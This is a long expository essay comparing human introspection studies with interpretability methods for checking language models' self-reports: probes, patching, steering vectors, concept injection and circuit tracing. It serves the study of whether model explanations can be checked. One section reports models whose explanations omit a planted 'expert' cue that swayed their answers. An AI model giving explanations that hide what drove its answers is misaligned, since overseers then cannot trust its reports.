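# Checking self-reports against known computation: what language models add to the study of introspection

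## What human studies of self-report could and could not check

People learn about their own mental states through introspection, and a self-report is what they tell others about those states. Doctors rely on self-reports when they ask how much something hurts, and social scientists do when they ask why someone voted, married or changed jobs. To check a self-report, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning knowledge of the internal state or process that comes from a source other than the report. Researchers have always had little such knowledge about human minds, and psychologists have spent decades looking for ways to work around this.

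Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make statements about themselves when asked how they reached an answer. But anyone with a copy of the model can read every number it computes in producing that answer, change some of the numbers and run it again. Researchers can therefore compare the model's report with the computation it is supposed to describe. People disagree about whether such reports count as introspection. The human experiments came first, and much of the argument about models repeats an earlier argument about people.

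### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

That argument took its modern form in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, where Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed what people can tell about their own judgements, choices and problem-solving. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to these processes, and that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it.

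Two of their own studies took place in shops and were presented as consumer surveys. Passers-by looked at a row of garments, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The experimenters had tried and failed to influence people with the smell of the clothes, but by accident they found an effect of position. People chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers asked about it directly.

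In a laboratory study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had picked because they might bring a particular answer to mind later. One pair was "ocean–moon", intended to prompt the answer "Tide", an American brand, when students were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never cited one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

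Nisbett and Wilson then described the word study to outside observers, who had not memorised any word pairs, and asked them how likely each pair was to bring out its target. The observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports about which pairs had influenced them, but both sets of judgements correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual influence. Much of the article's argument depends on this comparison, now often called an observer control. If people who were never in the experiment give the same answers as people who were, those answers don't require a special source of knowledge about oneself.

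The 1977 article describes the fullest version, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied four details in the file: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who saw no file estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions.

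| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about intelligence but had no idea about the rest. The observers did just as well on intelligence (.98) and just as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the difference to culture, since everyone knows that good grades count as evidence of intelligence, but there is no common rule that expecting to meet someone makes her more likeable. They therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, which a report passes only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

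What they believed they had found is called confabulation. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events without intending to deceive. Here it means a sincere-sounding report that was not caused by the state or process it describes. A confabulation can be true. A reader who says that the applicant's grades impressed her may be right, but she is still confabulating if she got the answer from general knowledge about grades rather than from anything that happened in her as she read.

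### What they knew and what they inferred

Nisbett and Wilson knew only the average effect of the word pairs. They controlled which students memorised "ocean–moon", and those students said "Tide" more often. At the average rates, twenty out of a hundred such students would give the target answer, and ten would have given it anyway. The pair therefore changed about ten students' answers, but the data don't show which ten. A student who explains his answer by saying that his mother uses Tide may be one of the other ten, and his explanation could then be entirely correct.

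Nisbett and Wilson ran into this problem when they tried to score awareness word by word. They divided the number of students who acknowledged an influence by the estimated number whom the word pair had influenced, and got ratios from 0 to 244%. For some words, far more students claimed an influence than had probably been influenced. The ratio can show that a group's reports are badly calibrated, but not that any particular student was wrong.

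Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the manipulated cause may have been only one of several, so a participant who named something else may have named the more important one. Shoppers, they added, may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have looked silly. They also accepted that the studies did not rule out accurate reports under other conditions, such as when people are coached beforehand and interrupted in mid-thought. And they conceded that self-reports had matched behaviour to some extent in research on the weights that clinicians and stockbrokers give to different cues.

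The process in each person's head was inferred from the match between participants and observers. That match is weaker evidence than it looks where both groups are right, because readers who truly observed their own reasoning about intelligence would agree just as closely with observers who merely knew that grades matter. Shared errors are stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why readers who had inspected their own processes when they rated their liking would make mistakes like those of people who never opened the file. Even so, each correlation in the table runs over five points, one for each factor, and each point is an average over many people, so it can hide a reader who was put off by the coffee and knew it.

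In an early reply, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found what they considered clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They proposed that psychologists ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the observer control was a confounded test of the thesis. It also attributed some of the data to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter expects of them.

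### Reports of current thoughts

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied differently in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepting most of the findings but blaming the questions. In their model, short-term memory briefly holds the few items a person is attending to, and the person can put those items into words. Some of them pass into long-term memory, from which recall is slower and less reliable. People cannot report steps that never enter short-term memory, such as recognizing a familiar face or carrying out a routine that practice has made automatic. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report the intermediate product 315 but not how she retrieved the sum of 3 and 4.

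On this account, the best reports are about a specific episode and are given while thinking aloud or immediately afterwards. (Ericsson and Simon also considered whether thinking aloud alters the thinking.) Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed instead asked questions that people could not answer from memory. In one, an interviewer told a participant that he had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked why he thought he had. The participant had never compared himself with the average, so he could only offer a theory. Other studies asked people how a story would have affected them if a passage had been left out.

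The two sides could interpret the same experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he set one cord swinging as if by chance. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent probing. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people were unaware of a cause of their own behavior. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint, while those who didn't mention it said the solution had come all at once. Their model predicts this for an act of recognition. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the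 useless one, so even the correct reports may have been guesses.

Ericsson and Simon cited impressive results for reports of current thoughts. In one card-sorting experiment, people said aloud which rule they were following before placing each card, and the placement matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is a demanding test of whether reports match behaviour, but it does not show how people came to hold the rule or what happened between stating it and placing the card.

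The two camps were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They classed all of this as mental content and denied only that people have access to mental processes. Ericsson and Simon replied that this content is exactly what short-term memory holds. The two sides still disagreed about whether people have any awareness of the process itself, and neither had a record of a process that could settle the question.

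### Choice blindness

Nearly thirty years later, a group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect mistaken self-reports in individuals. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, the same group (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of the 1977 article mixed because, although it was perhaps the most cited paper in recent research on consciousness, no experimental programme was continuing its work.

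Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then slid the chosen picture across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen he used a hidden second card, a technique from card magic, so that participants picked up the face they had just rejected. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked.

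Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something. These rates are inflated because a person who has caught one swap starts to watch for others. Without the trials that followed a first detection, they fall to about 8% and 20%. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar. The researchers call this failure to notice swaps choice blindness.

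People who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped faces found that these matched the ordinary ones in length, emotion, detail and confidence. Some explanations cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the face they had chosen, as when a participant praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who was not smiling.

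This is an improvement over group averages, as Johansson and colleagues stress, because it can show without statistics that one person's explanation is wrong. Someone who chose a blonde cannot have been drawn to her by dark hair. Participants might have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but those interviews also relied on self-report.

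However, the experimenters know only one thing that did not cause the choice. They don't know what did, and they know nothing about what caused the choices in ordinary trials, where no photographs were swapped. The paper mentions a radical reading, on which the explanations people gave in ordinary trials are also confabulations, since they look the same as those given after a swap. The data are consistent with this reading but don't support it. It is also possible that people holding the wrong photograph were quite accurately answering a slightly different question, namely what is attractive about this face.

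To test whether better questioning would help, a French team repeated the experiment with 30 students and the Swedish photographs (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013, *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*). After one of the three swaps, the interviewer handed the student the picture face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes leading the student back through the moment of choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how the student knew that the choice was made, but never asked why the student had made it. The student then turned the picture over. Students detected 80% of the swaps (20 of 25) with this help, against 33% (16 of 48) without it.

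The difference is large, though the sample is small and the interviewer knew which pictures had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that a second person at the table would have altered the trick, and they checked the transcripts for leading questions. They conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes through specific mental acts. However, they could only score whether a student remembered which face he or she had chosen. This is memory for content in Nisbett and Wilson's sense, which those two never denied that people have. The students also gave long accounts of how they chose, such as zooming in on a mouth or laying one face over another like a tracing. These accounts may well be accurate, but the experimenters had nothing to check them against.

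### Why brain imaging did not close the gap

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the most common method of brain scanning, is too coarse to supply the missing record. It tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag several seconds behind the nerve cells' activity, and it averages over small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of cells or more. It can show that a region grew more active while someone compared two faces, but not that the person chose one because of the smile rather than the hair.

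Researchers have trained software to recognise from a brain scan which of several pictures a person is looking at, and sometimes which one the person is imagining. The software learns from labelled examples. The experimenter can label a picture on a screen, but the label for a private state, such as a preference or a passing thought, usually comes from what the person said, so the software is calibrated against the same reports it is meant to check.

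Intervention is harder still. Researchers can disturb a patch of a human brain with magnetic pulses or electrodes, and patients sometimes report vivid experiences when a surgeon stimulates the cortex. But nobody can choose a thought, such as a thought of the ocean, put it into a person's brain and ask whether the person noticed. Researchers can use light to reactivate selected groups of brain cells in mice, but mice can't give verbal reports.

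### How a language model computes an answer

Researchers can both read and write a language model's internal states. An invented example can introduce the common terms for how they do this. Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same task as the Michigan students. The prompt is a list of word pairs that includes "ocean–moon", followed by the words "The first detergent that comes to mind is". The model continues with "Tide".

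The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In transformers, the design most current models use, each layer gathers information from earlier tokens, does more arithmetic and adds the result to the vector it received. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

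A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they change with every text. The weights, the much larger set of numbers that determine how each layer does its arithmetic, stay fixed after training.

With a language model, the experimenter can run the same text with "ocean–moon" and again with "table–chair" in its place, and read off the exact probability of "Tide" each time. If it is 20% in one run and 10% in the other, those figures describe one system on one occasion, whereas the students' figures described a group. The model's probabilities still do not show how the word pair had its effect, so researchers look inside the model to find out.

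A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The experimenter would collect activations at one layer for hundreds of lists, half with a pair about the sea and half without, and the probe would learn a weighted sum of those activations that distinguishes the two kinds of list. If the probe also works on new lists, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

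The logit lens needs no such training. It applies the model's final conversion into words to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the words the model would favour if it stopped there. The lens might show a jumble a third of the way up and "Tide" already leading by two thirds. The results can mislead at early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form that the final conversion is designed for.

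Patching tests whether particular activations cause an effect. The experimenter saves activations from the run with "ocean–moon" and copies some of them, such as those for one token at one layer, into the run with "table–chair". If this raises the probability of "Tide", the copied activations carry at least part of the influence of "ocean–moon". If the probability doesn't change, the experimenter tries copying activations from another token or layer.

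Experimenters can also add a concept to the model's activations that is not in the text. To build a steering vector for the ocean, they average the activations at one layer over many texts about the ocean, then subtract the average over texts on other subjects. Adding the result to the residual stream while the model works on an unrelated text tends to make the model write about the sea. The new activations are h + αv, where h is the original vector, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. For example, if the vectors had only three numbers, h = (2, 0, 1), v = (0, 3, 1) and α = 2 would give (2, 6, 3). Concept injection, an experiment that nobody can perform on a person, uses this method to test whether the model reports the addition. Researchers add a vector for a concept they chose, so they know what they added, and then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual.

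Experimenters can also alter a model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can give a model a new habit, such as preferring detergents with short names. The experimenter can then ask the model what it looks for in a detergent.

Commercial chatbots start as base models, which have learned only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. If someone asks a base model why it said "Tide", it produces a plausible continuation of the text, such as "My mother uses Tide" or a second question. Developers turn it into a post-trained assistant by training it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it replies in a consistent voice as an AI system. That training also covers how it talks about itself, so an assistant's answer "I don't have a favourite detergent" may come more from its developers' examples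 than from anything in the activations that produced "Tide".

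## Four kinds of ground truth about a model's computation

Researchers who can read and change a model's activations still have to decide what to compare its report with. They have used four kinds of ground truth: a state they planted in the model, a decision rule they trained into it, information they decoded with a probe, and a procedure they recovered by tracing the computation. An invented report shows how these can disagree.

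Suppose experimenters ask an assistant to choose between two detergents, Tide and the cheaper Mountain Meadow. It picks Tide and explains: "The sea was on my mind. I chose Tide because its name is short. I counted the letters in both names and compared them."

The remark about the sea is a claim that a state was present. The experimenters can check it because they added an ocean vector to the activations while the model read the question. They don't know from this alone whether the vector affected the choice.

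The remark about the short name is a claim about what caused the choice. Before the experiment, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on thousands of choices that followed a rule giving two points for a short name and one for a low price. Tide scores two and Mountain Meadow scores one, so the rule favours Tide because of its name. The experimenters can measure how closely the model follows the rule on new choices, but they don't know how it follows the rule or whether it did this time.

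The remark about counting is a claim about steps. The experimenters train a probe to read the number of letters in a name from the activations, and it correctly gives 4 and 14. So the counts were available to the model, but it may not have used them.

Finally, the experimenters trace the circuit, the internal components and connections that produced the answer. They find one route to "Tide" from components that respond to short words and another from components that respond to the sea. Neither route includes anything that looks like counting letters, but the trace may be incomplete.

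| Claim in the report | Planted state | Trained rule | Probe for letter counts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea was on my mind | Right | No verdict | No verdict | Right |
| I chose Tide for its short name | No verdict | Right | No verdict | Right, but leaves out the sea |
| I counted the letters | No verdict | No verdict | Consistent | Wrong |

The experimenters can test for the missing cause by asking the same question without the ocean vector. If the model now picks Mountain Meadow, the vector changed its choice on this occasion, even though the explanation fits the rule.

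### Planted states and trained rules

The label on a planted vector comes from the text the experimenter used to make it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made vectors for Anthropic's Claude models from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words. Each vector contains whatever set its word apart from the others, which might include the word's associations or the model's tendency to say it.

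Lindsey made another vector by comparing a prompt in capital letters with a control prompt. When Lindsey injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting, which Lindsey counted as correct. That seems reasonable, but the vector may represent both typography and shouting, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

The problem is worse for unlabeled vectors. Lindsey injected random vectors at high strength, and the model claimed to notice something on 9 of 100 trials. For these and for reversed concept vectors, it named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", in no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects the model confabulated the names but can't score them, because nobody knows what the vectors mean. The model may still have been right that something was there.

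Even with a good label, the experimenter can score only the part of the report about the planted concept. If a model adds that the thought felt "overly intense", the experimenter has nothing to check this against. Planting a state can also change more than the experimenter intended. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that adding a vector may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. When the vector was added at high strength, Lindsey's models became absorbed in the concept, and one given "dust" described a speck of dust as if it were there.

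A trained rule is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson had, because the experimenter knows what influences choices across many trials. The experimenter can also set the size of each influence and rerun any single choice. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models had some ability to identify tendencies they had learned in training.

But the rule that generated the training examples may not be the rule the model learned. If most short-named detergents in the examples were also cheap, a model that learned only to look for low prices would make nearly the same choices. The experimenters would then mark "I chose it for its short name" as correct when it was false. To avoid this, they need to vary name length and price separately and use new choices to estimate how much weight the model gives each. Those estimates still don't show the steps the model takes to reach a choice. As Barez and colleagues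 point out, the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

### Information that the model does not use

Probes have the advantage of working on states nobody planted. Their main weakness is that they can detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, its three internal units hold 5 (the sum of 2 and 3), 9 (the sum of all three) and 4. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output, which is 0 × 5 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4 = 9.

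A probe can read the 5 perfectly, but an experimenter could change the 5 to 500 and the output would still be 9. The probe's result is therefore not enough to confirm a report that the network added 2 and 3 first and then added 4.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that networks encoded properties irrelevant to their task, and that smaller networks did so less. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) described attempts to test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model got worse at its task. Sometimes the removal had little effect. The probe can also mislead, because a complex one may succeed by memorising its training examples (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

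In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features mattered to both the probe and the model's output, while others mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Much of what a probe relies on may therefore be a by-product of the computation.

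### Patches that create an effect

The usual remedy is to intervene, often by patching part of a state, but this can mislead too. Suppose a component's state consists of two numbers, a sea number and a Tide number. The sea number is 1 if the prompt mentions the sea and −1 if it doesn't, but later layers ignore it. The Tide number is 0 either way, although raising it would make later layers produce "Tide".

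Patching the whole state from the sea prompt changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on what the model says. This change, (2, 0), is the sum of two perpendicular parts, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Patching only the (1, 1) part gives (0, 1). The Tide number is now 1, so the model says "Tide". The experimenter concludes that this direction carries the influence of the sea, even though the Tide number was 0 in both original runs.

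In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this illusion as activating a dormant pathway. They found examples in factual recall and in a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The risk is greatest when researchers use an algorithm to search for the direction that changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the naming task that passed further tests, and they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

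Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing any such patch with a patch of the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the effects are 1 and −1, which sum to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. On a benchmark called CausalGym, a popular method for learning directions scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the same method to match the network's effect rather than to produce a larger one. They note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation. Whatever the explanation, a large effect from a learned patch is poor evidence that a report named the right cause.

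### How much of the computation a circuit covers

Of the four standards, only circuits address which steps a model took, which matters when checking whether a model has misdescribed how it does a sum. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace circuits through a more readable substitute for the model. They train a set of features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They label each feature by the texts that activate it, then draw a graph of which features strengthened which others on a particular prompt. To test the graph, they change a feature in the original model and see whether the predicted effects follow.

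On its own, their largest substitute for an 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To trace a single prompt, they add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes". This makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the errors. One of their scores measures how much of the important input in a graph comes from features rather than errors. It was 0.80 for one example and 0.70 for another after they cut the graph to 55 nodes to make it readable.

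A graph may omit the part of the computation that the model's report is about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because the method took as given the attention that moves information between tokens. If the model reported that it had remembered the date, the report could be true, but the graph could not be used to confirm or refute it. A later extension of the method covers attention as well.

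The number of steps found in a model's computation can depend on the tracing tool. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a layer-by-layer version of the method showed a chain of seven links between features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model whose circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gave the same answers, and the training penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but a model that truthfully reported two steps could be marked wrong because the tracing tool had merged them.

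Researchers also disagree about how to test a circuit. They usually disable the rest of the model and see whether the circuit still does the task, but they can disable the rest in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, re-examined three published circuits and found that, under a more precise test, two were much less faithful than reported. They argue that there is no single correct circuit until researchers specify the test.

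### The evidence standard in *What Would Falsify It?*

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a general rule for such evidence and applies it to models' explanations of their answers. The experiment gave four small open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question followed a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a certain option, always a wrong one, was correct.

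This cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the models and by about 30 in the fourth. Yet when the models were asked why they had chosen it, their explanations credited the expert in under 2% of cases for three models and in 6.4% for the other. This resembles the shoppers' explanations, which never mentioned the position of the stockings. But an explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence inside the run that produced the explanation.

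Under the proposed standard, a positive result counts only to the extent that it exceeds a matched control, which should go through the same procedure as the real test but carry no information about which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh set the pass marks before looking at the final test data.

One test was a search for a small set of components that carried the cue's influence on the explanation. In development work, the best components accounted for 1.85 times as much of the effect as matched random ones, short of the required factor of two. Another test patched states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the explanation output by 0.194. But states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from patching in states from another run, whichever run that was.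 With the prompts matched for length, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

The main test used a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. The fitted model explained 94% to 97% of the variation in held-out data. At the point where the language model gave its answer, Eftekharizadeh either erased this direction or replaced its value with the one for a different option. He then measured the change in the first word the language model was likely to use in its explanation, scaled so that 1 is the effect of changing the option in the prompt.

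The two controls were a random direction with typical geometry and a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels. Passing required the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio R = |control effect| / |cue effect| to be below 0.5.

- In Qwen3-1.7B, changing the cue direction had no measurable effect.
- In Qwen3-8B, replacing its value had a measurable effect of about 0.0001, which is negligible, and the result failed the comparison with the controls.
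- In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study. This clearly beat the random direction, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it.
- In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing its value had an effect of 0.00047 and passed. But the edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled-label control and twelve times as large as the edit for the random one, so its size may explain the result.

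The result for Llama-3.2-3B is the best argument for the standard, because a researcher using only the random control would have reported a success. In the detergent example, the experimenters should likewise fit a direction to scrambled letter counts, erase that direction too, and treat only the difference in effect as evidence that the model used the counts. They should also check that the two edits were about the same size.

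The study is much weaker evidence about explanations. Eftekharizadeh interprets the failures as "not established" and does not claim that the cue has no effect on explanations. The largest effect of the edits was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the prompt, so the edits missed nearly all of the cue's influence. One likely reason is that the expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the model explained itself, so the model could read it again. The design also required every model to explain the option the expert had named, even when the model had chosen a different one. Changing the expert's option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, so even a successful result would not have shown which of the two mattered.

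### Whether the numbers settle what a state means

A sceptic can grant that researchers have every number in a model and still deny that they know what any state is about. The tiny adding network is a good test of this objection because nothing in it is hidden. One of its units always holds the sum of the first two inputs, and nothing uses it. The network represents that sum if a state is about whatever it reliably varies with, but not if a state must also guide what the system does. More measurements won't settle which criterion is right, because both sides already agree on all the numbers.

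In large models, the labels are even less precise. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they might have labelled "say 'during'" was active in only some of the contexts, and they concede that their labels are usually much too coarse. Researchers can improve a label by testing it more widely, for instance by checking whether an ocean vector is active for the French word for "ocean" and makes the model more likely to mention salt or waves. Such tests rule out many rival labels, though some close ones, such as "sea", may still fit.

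The objection is therefore serious for any score that depends on naming a state, because anyone who accepts "shouting" for a vector made from capital letters has already assumed something about what the vector means. But experimenters can check some claims without a label. They know whether they added a vector, and they can see whether the report changes when they add a different one. If the model claims that it would have picked Mountain Meadow if Tide had a longer name, they can lengthen the name and check whether the model then picks Mountain Meadow.

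The claim about counting letters is harder to check. Experimenters can test whether changing the encoded letter counts changes the model's choice. If it does, they still have to decide whether the model counted the letters or had merely learned which words are short.

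## Accuracy, causal grounding and privileged access

If a model reports that it is thinking about the sea while an experimenter adds a vector representing the ocean to its activations, the report is accurate. Researchers disagree about what else the report needs to count as introspection. Some require only that the vector caused it. Others also require that the model report its state more accurately than an outsider could, or that it represent the state as its own.

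### Four definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the most permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied the definition to replies from Google's Gemini models.

Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and described its writing process in the same reply. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan think the description imitates what human writers say about their work, so they don't count it as introspection.

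Another reply was about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If the only candidates for the next word were "grey", with a logit of 2, and "purple", with a logit of 0, "purple" would have a probability of 2% at temperature 0.5 and 21% at temperature 1.5. The division happens after the last layer, so the temperature isn't directly available in the model's activations. The model can only infer it from how odd its earlier text is. At temperature 0.5, Gemini described its answers as consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

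Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example about a thermometer. Someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the reading when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, and her temperature caused her answer, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about one's own internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

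They also doubted that models are good at judging their own temperature. They had four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged each other's. But no model beat chance, so the study is weak evidence about privileged access. A single short sentence may contain too little information for any model to judge the temperature well.

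Lindsey sets four criteria. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature case. The model must also have a metacognitive representation of the state, meaning that it registers the state internally before or while reporting it.

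Lindsey explains the last criterion with an example in which someone pushes a model towards the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. The report is accurate and grounded, but the model did not recognize anything about its state until it produced the word. Lindsey therefore tests whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" does not in itself make "yes" a more likely answer. Lindsey concedes that these experiments provide only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

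Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require two things for introspection. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a second-order representation, whose content is another of the model's own representations rather than the outside world. They compare this to reflection in some programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves. Merely using activations can't be enough, because every layer of a transformer does that. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, yet nobody calls that introspection.

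They apply this demand only to introspection in a strong sense, which would require a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. They acknowledge that some philosophers think people learn about themselves by ordinary inference, and don't claim that the researchers they criticise had the strong sense in mind.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model says "the ocean" whenever anyone asks what is on its mind, and an experimenter happens to inject an ocean vector. The report is true only by luck, so it fails all four definitions. Injecting a different vector would show this, because the model would still say "the ocean".

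A harder case is a model that says "the ocean" in response to any disturbance. When the injected vector does represent the ocean, the report is accurate and, this time, the vector caused it, so Comșa and Shanahan's definition seems to count it as introspection. Lindsey's wording is stricter because it requires the description to change when the state does. Under that criterion, the model can get credit for reporting that something was there, but not for naming the ocean.

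In the second case, from Singh and colleagues, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state exceeds a threshold. The norm is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the earlier injection example, the vector (2, 0, 1) became (2, 6, 3), so its norm rose from about 2.2 to 7. A rule with a threshold of 5 would detect this change every time. The rule works much like a thermostat, and it is accurate and grounded.

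Whether the rule has privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to examine. Someone who sees only the text can't tell that anything happened, but someone who can read the activations can compute the same norm just as easily. Singh and colleagues argue that the rule detects a property of the state without representing it as a state, and that its reports could be identical to those of a real monitor. They suggest telling the two apart with cases where an intervention leaves the norm unchanged, or where the norm rises without an intervention. For example, adding (−2, 2, 0) to the original vector gives (0, 2, 1), which has the same norm, so the rule would miss the change. It would also give a false alarm if an unusual text pushed the norm above 5.

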